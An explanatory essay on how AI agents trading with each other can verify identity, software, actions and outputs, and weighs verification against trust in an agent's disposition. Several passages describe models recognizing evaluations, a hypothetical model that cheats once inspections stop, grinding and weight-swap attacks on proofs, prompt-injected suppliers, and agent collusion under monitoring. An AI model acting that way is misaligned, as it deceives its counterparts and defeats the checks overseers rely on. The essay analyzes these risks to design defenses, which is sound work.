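Verification means checking a claim, action or result against evidence that does not depend on the trusted party's word. An auditor with access to a seller's records can check several things, and a pass on one may not be evidence about the others. A buying agent dealing with a supplier's agent has five things to check.

| What the buying agent wants to know | How it can check | What a pass proves |
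|---|---|---|
| Who the supplier's agent is | Digital signature | Someone used the supplier's private key |
| What software the agent runs | Attestation by secure hardware | A genuine chip loaded exactly this software |
| What the agent did | Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed the record since the agent made it |
| | Zero-knowledge proof of a computation | This model gave this output for this input |
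| Whether its output is correct | Test or formal proof | The output has the properties that the test or proof covers |
| How it will behave in future | Behavioral evaluation | It behaved well in the cases that evaluators tried |

A signature lets the buying agent identify whom to hold responsible. Most of the other checks also need a signature, because someone has to sign the log or the attestation.

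### The software an agent runs

Attestation is signed evidence, often from secure hardware, of which software is running on a machine. The hardware is usually a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms* (2022) compares several designs, including Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. A typical check has four steps:

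1. The buying agent sends the supplier's machine a new random number.
2. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The buying agent checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. The random number shows that the answer isn't a recording of an earlier one.

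If the hash covers the agent's instructions and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), a pass shows that the supplier has not swapped the model since someone last tested it, which a rating can't show. But the supplier can still change anything the hash leaves out, such as the notes the agent reads before each deal.

The buyer also has to trust the chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists the assumptions this requires, for example that nobody leaked the chip's secret key during manufacture and that an attacker who holds the chip cannot extract the key cheaply. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* stresses that attestation covers software and configuration, but not who has physical control of the machine. It reports that this weakness had long been visible and that in 2025 someone built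 the hardware to exploit it. The weakness matters a great deal in a market, where the supplier usually owns or rents the machine that produces the attestation.

A genuine machine can pass the check while the buyer's data goes to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that divert a connection, so that the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attacks.

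### What an agent did

In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If the supplier rewrites its March entry, the hash of that entry changes and no longer matches the one stored in April's entry. The supplier could also recompute every later entry, but a buyer that kept a copy of the latest hash would notice. Hu and Rong mention that agents can publish such hashes on a blockchain, where anyone can compare them.

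An intact log can still be false. If the supplier's agent writes "batch tested, passed" without testing anything, the log preserves the lie perfectly.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a buyer has two metal samples that look identical to it, and a supplier says it can tell them apart by a secret method. The buyer takes the samples behind a screen, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and brings them out. The supplier says whether the buyer swapped them. A supplier that can't tell them apart will guess right half the time, so its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the buyer is convinced that the supplier can tell the samples apart but has learned nothing about the method.

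The buyer is now convinced that the supplier can tell the samples apart, but that doesn't prove they are different alloys. The supplier could be relying on a tiny scratch on one of them.

Proofs about computations also rely on random questions. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the prover first writes the computation as a large set of equations. It then commits to all the values in them by publishing a short fingerprint of the values, so that it can't change them later. Finally, it answers random questions about those values. If the prover has cheated anywhere, it will almost certainly fail to answer one of the questions correctly.

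For a language model, such a proof can show that a model with a particular fingerprint produced a given output from a given prompt. The buyer still needs to know which model the fingerprint belongs to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that when the weights are secret, a proof may show only that some set of weights produces the output. A dishonest provider could generate a valid proof using trivial weights that take far less computation to run than the advertised model.

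Even with the right fingerprint, the proof shows only that the supplier's model wrote the output, not that the output is true. The model could write that the brackets meet the specification when they don't.

### Whether the output is correct

Sometimes the buying agent can check a result directly without knowing how the other agent produced it. Suppose the manufacturer orders a program that sorts its stock lists. The manufacturer could test the program on 1,000 lists, but the program might fail on the next one. A formal proof, which a computer can check step by step, could show that the program puts every possible list in order.

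A proof that a sorting program's output is always in order doesn't show that the program sorts correctly. A program that throws the list away and returns an empty one would also meet that requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The statement to be proved must also require the program to keep every item. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) makes the general point that formal proofs are very sensitive to the wording of the theorem, and that checking the wording often takes human experts.

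*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with the help of Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other improves on known attacks against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. The HAWK attack is easy to check against a weaker version of the scheme, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. The AES attack is a subtler speedup, so checking it takes expert work. A buying agent could safely accept a result like the HAWK attack from a stranger, provided it runs the code on an isolated machine.

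### How an agent will behave in future

Evaluators can put an agent through many scenarios and count how often it misbehaves. An agent that misbehaves 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent scenarios without misbehaving. Passing all 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%, as long as real orders resemble the scenarios. An opponent will look for orders that differ from them. The agent may also recognize that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in its simulated vending business.

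Attestation can show that the supplier still runs the model that passed the evaluation. But it does not show what that model will do with a new input. The weights determine how the model responds to every message, or how likely each response is, yet in general the only way to find out is to run it. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible messages, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of just 20 tokens.

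Suppose a supplier's model deals honestly unless a message reveals that the buyer has cancelled its inspections. If the evaluators never mention cancelled inspections, the model passes the evaluation. Attestation then confirms that the approved model is running, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms that it wrote the dishonest offer. The buyer still loses 80, even though both confirmations are correct. Hu and Rong write that proofs catch incorrect results and some deception but do not directly solve misaligned goals.

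### Programs that read each other's code

Some programs are simple enough that reading the code shows what they will do. Game theorists have found that this can let two strangers cooperate even if they will never meet again.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Friedman and Resnick's model, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Two players who simply choose an action will both defect.

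In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's code, then cooperates or defects. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests treating a program that never finishes as if it had defected.

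The simplest cooperative program is "cooperate if your code equals mine; otherwise defect." *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to a 1984 paper by McAfee. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 1. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects. The player who switched then gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, so neither player can gain by switching.

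This works without a second round, a stake or a court. A player can't promise to cooperate and then defect, because a program that would do so has different code, and the other program can detect the difference before it acts. But cooperation isn't guaranteed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that two programs that always play an equilibrium of the original game are also in program equilibrium. For example, if one program always defects, the other can't do better than to defect too.

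The equality test is also fragile, because one extra space in one program's code makes both programs defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two agents, one written in C++ and the other in Python, that defect against each other.

A more robust program bases its choice on what the other program will do, not on how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) develops this approach using mathematical logic. Its best-known program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If X is provable,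 each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes X true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove X.

1. If X is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each will then cooperate, which makes X true.
3. The formal system can follow this reasoning from the two programs' code, so it can prove that if X is provable, X is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove X. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

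FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because it finds no proof that the program will cooperate. The original version assumes that a program can search through proofs without limit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* shows that programs with limited computing power can cooperate in a similar way, including many pairs with different code.

Other programs simulate their opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one that cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and does what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but after 20 runs on average, one cooperates immediately and the others copy it. The program also cooperates with a cheat 5% of the time. With three players, a run that doesn't cooperate immediately has to simulate two others, so each run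 starts 1.9 new ones on average and the simulations may never end.

Sellers could use the same methods to fix prices. When parts cost 10, two sellers' programs could each charge 15 if their code matches and 10 if it doesn't. Neither seller would gain by undercutting the other, even if they met only once.

### Why large neural networks are harder to read

A program can easily check whether two neural networks are identical by comparing their hashes. But agents that work for different firms have different instructions, so their complete code never matches. If they compare only the weights, an honest supplier and a swindler that use the same model will match.

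The proof-based approach would require a theorem about how a large language model, with its billions of weights, responds to anything a counterpart might write. Researchers have no practical way to prove such a theorem, and even defining "honest" precisely for it is hard.

Simulation is more realistic, but it requires a copy of the other agent. Developers keep the weights of most leading models secret, and a supplier would be foolish to hand over its agent's instructions, because a buyer could run the agent repeatedly to find the lowest price the agent would accept. The simulation might also differ from the real negotiation. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that a model's output can vary with the order in which the hardware does its arithmetic, and that one changed token changes everything after it.

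There has been little work on program equilibrium with machine learning. In 2022, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, which explored whether agents could cooperate with opponents similar but not identical to them, identified only one published paper on the subject. Relying on similarity would be difficult for a buying agent, because two models can behave alike in every case it has compared and still differ on an order that matters.

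A practical alternative is for the agents to negotiate in ordinary language, then write the deal as a short program that releases the payment when a named laboratory reports the right alloy. Each agent can read and test a ten-line program. The program controls only the payment, though, and cannot make anyone cast good steel.

### What a check is worth

A perfect check may still cost more than it saves. With 20 to gain, 80 to lose and a probability p of 0.9 that the parts are good, relying on the supplier without a check is worth 10 on average. If a perfect check costs c and the agent can cancel for free when the parts fail, it gains 20 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, so the order is worth 18 − c on average. Checking is worthwhile when c is below 8, the average loss it prevents.

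| Chance that the parts are good, p | Value of the best choice without a check | Value with a free, perfect check | Most that a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (decline) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0 (decline) | 14 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 0 (either) | 16 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 10 (accept) | 18 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 19 (accept) | 19.8 | 0.8 |

A check is worth most at the threshold of 0.8, where the agent has equal reason to accept or decline. Below the threshold, a check is valuable because it lets the agent accept good deals it would otherwise turn down.

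A check is worth less if it makes mistakes. When p is 0.9, a check that misses one bad batch in ten is worth at most 7.2. If it also rejects one good batch in twenty, it is worth at most 6.3.

The check also has to address the cause of the loss. Suppose one bad order in ten happens because the supplier used a cheaper model than it advertised, and the rest happen because of bad metal. Perfect proof of which model answered prevents only a tenth of the losses, so it is worth at most 0.8.

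### What it costs to prove which model answered

Proving a model's computation has become much faster. In November 2025, *DiFR* described zero-knowledge proofs as impractical for language models in real use, citing a general-purpose system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. A year later, Solberg's system, Sable, could prove a 32-billion-parameter model's computation over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The whole proof costs about 6.4 cents.

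Xia and colleagues and Solberg report figures for several systems:

| System | Model | Approximate proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 0.7 seconds | A server without a GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.02 seconds | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.02 seconds | One H100 GPU |
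| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 16 billion active per token | 0.01 seconds | One H100 GPU |

The figures are only roughly comparable because the systems differ in hardware and in what they prove. FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, processes windows of 1,024 tokens but by default checks only one output token per proof, while Sable checks every token of a reply and where the reply stops.

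Generating a Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and are about 19 megabytes.

Sable also replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so that exact proofs are possible. The two versions differ on the most likely next token about 14% of the time, although their scores on standard tests stay close for the two models that Solberg tested this way. A provider has to serve customers the whole-number version, because a proof about that version is not evidence about the original.

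*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, called such provers "early-stage infrastructure". Judging by the November figures, they seem practical for an important negotiation, but hardly for every message.

Methods that require less computation give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the whole computation and then reveals only small parts of it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM takes 388 seconds. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that accepts results by default, reruns the computation only if someone disputes the result, and penalizes a provider caught cheating. This requires little more computation than running the model normally, but it offers protection only if someone is watching for bad results.

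### Repeated attempts against a check

If a check catches 99% of bad submissions and a cheat can make 100 independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. After 500 tries, it is over 99%. To keep the chance to 1% over 100 tries, the check would have to catch 99.99% of bad submissions.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If every submission has the same defect and the check always catches it, trying again doesn't help. If the check gives a reason for each rejection, the cheat can improve the next submission and may need far fewer than 100 attempts. A person might take days to write a hundred versions of a false test report, but an AI agent can write them in minutes and send each one to a different buyer.

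Charging for each attempt can make cheating unprofitable. If a cheat stands to gain 100 and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each attempt is worth 1 on average, so a fee slightly above 1 is enough. An honest supplier would normally pay the fee once. Buyers can also limit the number of attempts, but they have to count them per principal, because a Sybil attacker can use a new name each time.

Neither measure works if a cheating supplier can run the check in private, which it can do when the buying agent's reviewer is a publicly available model with known instructions. The buyer would do better to keep part of the check secret, or to choose that part at random after the supplier has submitted its work.

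Timing matters in the same way when a verifier checks only a sample of a computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs that cover only some of a model's layers, and applies them to models with up to 70 billion parameters. Suppose a model has 80 layers and the verifier checks 8 at random. The verifier will always catch a provider that has replaced every layer, but it will miss a change to a single layer nine times in ten. If the provider can see which layers will be checked and start over, it could keep trying until the sample misses its changes, an attack known as grinding. The verifier can prevent this by drawing the sample itself, once, after the provider has committed to the computation.

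Full cryptographic proofs withstand repeated guessing far better. Solberg puts the chance that a false Sable proof passes at about 2⁻¹⁰³, or one in 10³¹, so even a trillion tries would almost certainly fail. But that figure assumes the cryptography is sound and the software has no bugs, and someone who finds a flaw in either may need only one try.

### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency, NIST. Both are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

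Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up the same move. Its advisory listed algorithms to look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers from this list that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many digital signatures rely on, "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already favored the alternatives the agency now recommends. Both still think organizations should move quickly.

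If Valsorda is right, an attacker with enough resources could eventually forge the signatures on agents' cards, payment authorizations and contracts. Valsorda warns that identity checks are safe only once a system rejects all vulnerable keys, so replacing one firm's keys would not be enough. Attestation could be harder to fix, because some of its keys are built into chips.

Some zero-knowledge proofs would be affected more than others. zkLLM uses pairing-based cryptography, which is on the NSA's list. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions, so a weakness in elliptic curves would not undermine them. A buying agent should therefore record which algorithm each signature and proof uses, and be ready to stop accepting any of those algorithms.

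### Checking claims about the physical world

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools that agents could use to check one another. In its February 2026 research plan, *Scaling Trust*, ARIA judged that programmable cryptography, which includes zero-knowledge proofs, was "not practical yet for many applications". Secure hardware could already do similar jobs, but with weaker guarantees. ARIA suggested using hardware when little is at stake, and cryptography for more important interactions where the overhead is acceptable.

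The plan also lists things agents might do that people cannot, such as reading each other's code or proving that they have erased information. Such a proof would let a supplier show confidential records to a buyer's agent and know that the agent had erased them afterwards. ARIA acknowledges the danger that agents good at cryptography could use it to form cartels against humans.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme now has nearly £50 million. Its centerpiece, the Arena, will be a physical space in the UK where agents run small organizations that trade with one another and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organizations, while others earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. Because the attacking teams can adapt, the Arena should test agents' behavior harder than a fixed set of scenarios would. ARIA plans to open it in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

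One of the programme's grants, worth £2.4 million, pays for the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a research centre announced in November 2026. CCTI addresses a problem very close to the buying agent's. A supplier's agent tells a manufacturer's agent that the supplier's parts meet the specification and its finances are sound, but the records that would prove this are confidential. CCTI wants to attach signed evidence to data at its source, then prove that the data support the claim without disclosing anything else. It hypothesises that this will help agents reach agreements.

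With such a system, the supplier of the cracked brackets might have had to prove that a sensor in its foundry had measured the right alloy. The proof could be valid even if the brackets were bad, because the supplier could have held a piece of good steel in front of the sensor. ARIA lists how an agent can verify that a sensor reading is authentic, or that a manufacturing process took place as claimed, as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, the manufacturer will need a person to inspect the sensor or a laboratory to test the brackets.

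## Whether verification should replace trust in an agent's disposition

Some engineers think agents should stop judging one another's character and rely only on evidence they can check. In a guest column for SiliconANGLE, *Agents expose the limitations of trust* (2026), Renee Davis argues that companies spend too much effort asking which platform to trust. She says they should ask what evidence a system produces and whether someone independent can verify it. Hu and Rong similarly advise designers of agent markets to "start trustless, then relax".

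The argument for relying on verification has three premises:

1. Nobody can observe an agent's disposition directly, and an update, a prompt or injected text may change it.
2. Verification works whatever the agent's disposition is.
3. The parties can specify what matters in a dealing and check it at an acceptable cost.

If all three premises are true, the buying agent can ignore the supplier's character. The third is the most demanding, because even an independent check is of little use if it misses what matters.

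### Evidence about a disposition

People can't observe one another's dispositions either. The philosopher Onora O'Neill explains in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, because fraud fails if everyone can detect it. People still judge honesty from indirect evidence, and an AI agent can leave more such evidence than a person does.

Evaluators can test one model in thousands of situations, and its developer may publish documents describing the behavior it trained for. The behavior of the model's copies is further evidence. If 10,000 copies fill 20 orders each, and the model tends to cheat on one order in 10,000, the copies will cheat on about 20 orders in total. No single customer would see a pattern, but customers who pooled their reports might.

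Training documents are weaker evidence than conduct because they describe what the developer wanted. Hadfield and Koh compare the reward a developer uses in training to a contract. Neither can cover every case, so a model may learn something its developer did not intend. In one experiment they cite, a model trained to write code with security flaws also suggested that a user with marriage troubles hire an assassin.

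That experiment shows that developers can change a model's character by accident. It also suggests that bad conduct can spread from one kind of task to another. If so, when a supplier's agent lies about small things, the buying agent has reason to doubt it about large ones.

Evaluations are less informative if a model can tell when it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.8 often could. Suppose 80% of models are honest and the other 20% cheat whenever they think nobody is testing them. If the cheats recognize every test, every model passes, and the chance that a passing model is honest stays at 80% however many tests it takes. If the cheats fail to recognize one test in a hundred, only about 5% of them pass 300 tests, and the chance that a passing model is honest rises to about 99%. Evaluators therefore learn more from a few tests that look exactly like real work than from thousands that don't.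 The most realistic test is for a buyer to inspect a real order long after delivery.

Sudden changes in an agent's disposition are a more serious problem than the difficulty of observing it. A person's honesty seldom disappears overnight, but an operator can replace an agent's model in minutes. Hu and Rong recommend that trust lapse when an agent gets new weights or a new owner, or suffers a security incident, and that a major update put it on probation. This works if the buyer learns of the change.

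Trusting an agent's disposition doesn't protect against prompt injection, which can redirect an unchanged agent in the middle of a deal. If attackers control one in twenty suppliers' agents and make them ship scrap, the probability that a supplier delivers usable goods can't exceed 0.95, even if the buying agent is certain that every supplier is honest. The risk that an agent has been altered or hijacked is therefore a good reason to distrust old evidence about it and to prepare for hijacking, but not to treat an agent with a good record like one with a bad record.

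### Every check depends on someone

A buyer who relies on a laboratory's report about a supplier's brackets has to trust the laboratory instead of the supplier. Attestation requires trust in the company that made the chip, and the usefulness of a formal proof depends on which statement somebody chose to prove. O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that every measure against betrayal, however elaborate, must rest on trust in the end. She sees no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians, and writes that "at some point we just have to trust."

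Davis thinks a company still relies on old assumptions if its evidence depends primarily on trusting the vendor, the infrastructure or the software. A strict reading of this test would rule out every system, because someone had to build the hardware and write the program that does the checking.

But a check can be valuable even when it depends on several people. Suppose a test of the brackets involves five parties, each reliable 98% of the time, so all five do their jobs about 90% of the time. When any of them fails, every batch passes. If 90% of batches are good to begin with, a pass still raises the probability that a batch is good to about 99%. If the supplier can get half of its bad batches approved by bribing the least honest of the five, a pass raises that probability to only about 95%.

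Verification moves trust from the party being checked to the checker, which is an improvement if the checker is easier to rely on. A program that checks proofs can be short enough for experts to read in full, and any of its many users might find a fault. No one can read a large language model in the same way. A laboratory that tests a supplier's brackets usually has less to gain from passing a batch than the supplier does, unless it gets most of its work from that supplier.

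The supplier must also have no influence over how the buyer checks it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which models a long-lived agent working for one principal, states that one of its theorems fails if the agent can influence which channel checks it. A supplier has that influence if it chooses the laboratory. Its agent could also have it by wording a report so that the buyer's software sends the batch for a quick inspection instead of a full test.

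When the checker is itself a language model, the check depends on that model's disposition. A reviewer that gives in to flattery or gets careless after a hundred good batches will approve things it shouldn't. The buying agent's disposition matters too, because that agent decides whether to order a test and what to tell the manufacturer about the result. Anthropic found that its models knew sources could have motives to mislead but often didn't act on this. ARIA wants agents to report to their users in a form users can inspect and verify, which would help. So the second premise can be true of the supplier, but someone on the buyer's side still has to be disposed to check properly.

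### What no contract specifies

Kessler and Leider observe that most contracts are remarkably simple and often leave out terms that would be useful and feasible. Economists have proposed several reasons, including the cost of writing contracts, outcomes that nobody can verify, and events that nobody foresaw.

AI agents may greatly reduce the cost of writing contracts. ARIA gives the example of a delivery vehicle whose agent pays residents' agents a small pollution fee for entering their street. Today no one would draft a contract over two pence of pollution. But cheaper drafting doesn't help when no one can verify a term or no one thought of it.

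Advice is hard to verify. Suppose a manufacturer asks an engineering firm's agent whether a lighter bracket would work. It may take ten years to learn whether the answer was right, and even then the outcome may not show how careful the advice was, because luck also affects it. A second agent can review the reasoning, but then the manufacturer relies on the second agent's judgment.

It is even harder to check whether an agent has given the warnings it should. Suppose an order for brackets specifies the steel, the size and the delivery date. From the address, the supplier's agent realizes that the brackets will hang on a seafront, where salt will ruin their coating within two winters. The brackets pass every test in the contract, and only an agent inclined to look after the buyer's interests will mention the coating.

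The manufacturer could pay for each warning, but it would probably receive many useless ones. It could instead penalize the supplier for staying silent, but it would have to prove that the supplier's agent had noticed the problem. A log of the agent's reasoning might show this, though an agent that expects buyers to read the log has a reason to leave the problem out.

A buyer can estimate what a supplier's agent's disposition to warn is worth. Suppose ten orders in a hundred go wrong, seven because of defects that the contract rules out and three because of something nobody wrote down. If the buyer gains 20 on a good order and loses 80 on a bad one, an order is worth 10 on average. A free and perfect check for the listed defects raises that to 15.6. If the agent also warns the buyer in two of the other three cases, early enough to cancel, the average rises to 17.2. The disposition to warn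 adds 1.6 per order, which no test in the contract could provide because the contract doesn't list those problems.

Checking some qualities can also make the others worse. If the supplier responds to the metal test by saving money on coatings, it might eliminate all seven listed defects but increase the unlisted ones from three to eight. The order would then be worth only 12. O'Neill describes the same effect in British public services, where officials choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure. If one examination board sets easier papers, schools have a reason to choose it even if its syllabus is worse.

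In *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust*, Sitkin and Roth explain why rules and contracts often fail to restore trust within organizations. They distinguish doubts about whether someone will perform a particular task reliably from doubts about whether that person shares one's values. In their theory, formal rules address only doubts about reliability. The seafront order raises doubts about values, because the manufacturer needs a supplier that cares whether the brackets last.

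Buyers have a similar problem with their own agents. Hadfield and Koh argue that people can't fully specify what they want an agent to choose for them, just as they can't write a complete contract. ARIA hopes to build tools that turn a user's vague wishes into a formal policy, and asks how to avoid losing control of an agent if the policy is wrong. If the manufacturer forgets to mention the sea air, the buying agent won't check for it, even if it verifies everything else on the list.

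The third premise is true for some transactions, such as a payment, a sorted list or a mathematical proof, where the buying agent can ignore the other agent's character once it has a sound way to check the result. The premise is false for advice, care and most long projects, which are also among the services people would most like to delegate.

### Whether control makes people less trustworthy

Control might also discourage good conduct that would have occurred without it. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this on people in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They gave one player, called the agent, 120 points and another player, the principal, none. The agent could give up any number of points, and the principal received two for each. Beforehand, the principal could set a minimum transfer or leave the amount to the agent. Each agent stated how many points they would give up in each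 case.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given up under the minimum | Average given up when free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Requiring agents to give a minimum amount made selfish agents give more, but other agents gave less than they would have given freely. With a minimum of 5, the second effect was so large that the requirement halved the principal's income. With a minimum of 20, the two effects almost cancelled out.

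Later experiments found weaker effects. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the low and medium treatments four times with 476 people. They largely confirmed that some people give less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit of control. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) note that results differ between countries and suggest that a country's institutions may influence how people react to control.

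Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied how contracts affect the trustor in a 2002 experiment, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers*. One player received $8 and could keep it or pass it to a second player, which tripled it to $24. The second player could then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. In some pairs, the first player learned that the second had opted for a binding contract, and after two rounds learned that the second had now rejected it.

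All the first players passed the money on while the contract was in force, but only about 40% did so once it was gone. In pairs that never had a contract, about 86% of first players passed the money on at the start, and this rate did not drop similarly in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that players with a contract had credited their partners' good behavior to the contract rather than to the partners. But some of the drop may have come from suspicion of partners who turned down a contract after two rounds.

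If an AI agent buying under a contract tests every batch and the supplier knows it, fifty good batches are almost no evidence of what the supplier would send untested. Complete verification protects the buyer today, but the buyer learns little about the supplier's disposition, which it will need to know if the tests ever stop.

The evidence on people is mixed. Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* cites a growing body of research in which strong, conspicuous enforcement weakened people's own motivation to cooperate. But WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* describes a study of firms by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, who found that detailed contracts and informal cooperation support each other. A contract may prevent quarrels by making clear what each side expects, but it may seem insulting if one partner imposes it as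 a minimum.

### Measurements in AI agents

The closest measurements in AI agents come from different kinds of experiment. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that collusion generally became only slightly less severe when researchers told agents that someone would monitor their behavior, their thoughts or both. It became significantly worse in one case, where the agent's instructions hinted at collusion and researchers had told it that they would monitor its thoughts.

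That one case looks like the human reaction to control, but it is weak evidence. The researchers used two small models to judge how collusive the agents' written reasoning was, and an agent told about monitoring might write differently without being any more willing to collude. The experiment also differs from Falk and Kosfeld's, in which principals removed a choice rather than adding a warning.

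*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested whether promising language models money for accuracy would improve their performance on the kind of tedious task economists use to measure people's effort. The promise made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the models to behave like human participants. If models don't respond to a promised reward as people do, they may not resent control as people do either.

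*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game by Kirshner and colleagues in which models acted as principals, hiring other models and choosing whether to offer them an incentive contract, a bonus or simple trust. The models tended to choose enforceable incentives over trust, and more deliberation brought their behavior closer to what game theory predicts. A market of such agents may therefore rely heavily on control, whether or not control works best.

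One of the human results may be especially relevant to AI agents. In an extra experiment, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues paid 228 people a flat fee, so their choices in the game didn't affect their earnings. The hidden costs of control then clearly outweighed the benefits. An AI agent similarly doesn't keep the money it makes, so a model that has learned from human writing how people react to distrust could imitate the reaction without losing any money. This is a guess, but having models play Falk and Kosfeld's game could test it.

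Control can also do harm during training, because a model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it dishonestly. Evidence that models don't resent monitoring wouldn't remove this danger, since a model can learn to cheat without resentment.

### Well-placed trust

O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, whereas debates about control often assume that more trust is better. Investors who trusted the swindler Bernard Madoff were harmed by judging badly, as were parents who trusted too little and refused a measles vaccine because they thought it riskier than the disease.

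The same standard applies to agents. Suppose 80 of 100 suppliers are honest. A buying agent that accepts all of them gains 1,600 from the honest ones and loses 1,600 to the others, so it makes nothing. A more selective agent that accepts only 60, of whom 58 are honest, makes 1,000. An agent that refuses everyone also makes nothing, so operators should count the honest suppliers their agents reject as well as the dishonest ones they accept.

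O'Neill holds that audits and similar systems can help in two ways, by giving people a reason to behave well and by giving outsiders evidence about whom to trust. A system may give people a reason to behave well but still not help outsiders decide whom to trust, if they can't understand the evidence. AI agents could ease this problem, since they can read a thousand-page audit in moments. But the manufacturer still has to understand why its agent trusted the supplier, or it will be trusting its own agent instead.

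### For and against a trustless default

Hu and Rong don't propose that agents verify everything. They sort actions into four tiers and require stronger evidence as the possible harm grows.

| Tier | Typical action | What the other agent must provide |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reading public information or drafting text | Its own description of itself and any credentials it has |
| T1 | A small, reversible payment | A signed authorization, a lasting receipt and a small refundable deposit |
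| T2 | A purchase with serious consequences | Attestation, a proof or several independent validators, plus a stake or insurance that covers the worst loss |
| T3 | Anything that could cost lives | All of these, plus human approval and limits that no one can override |

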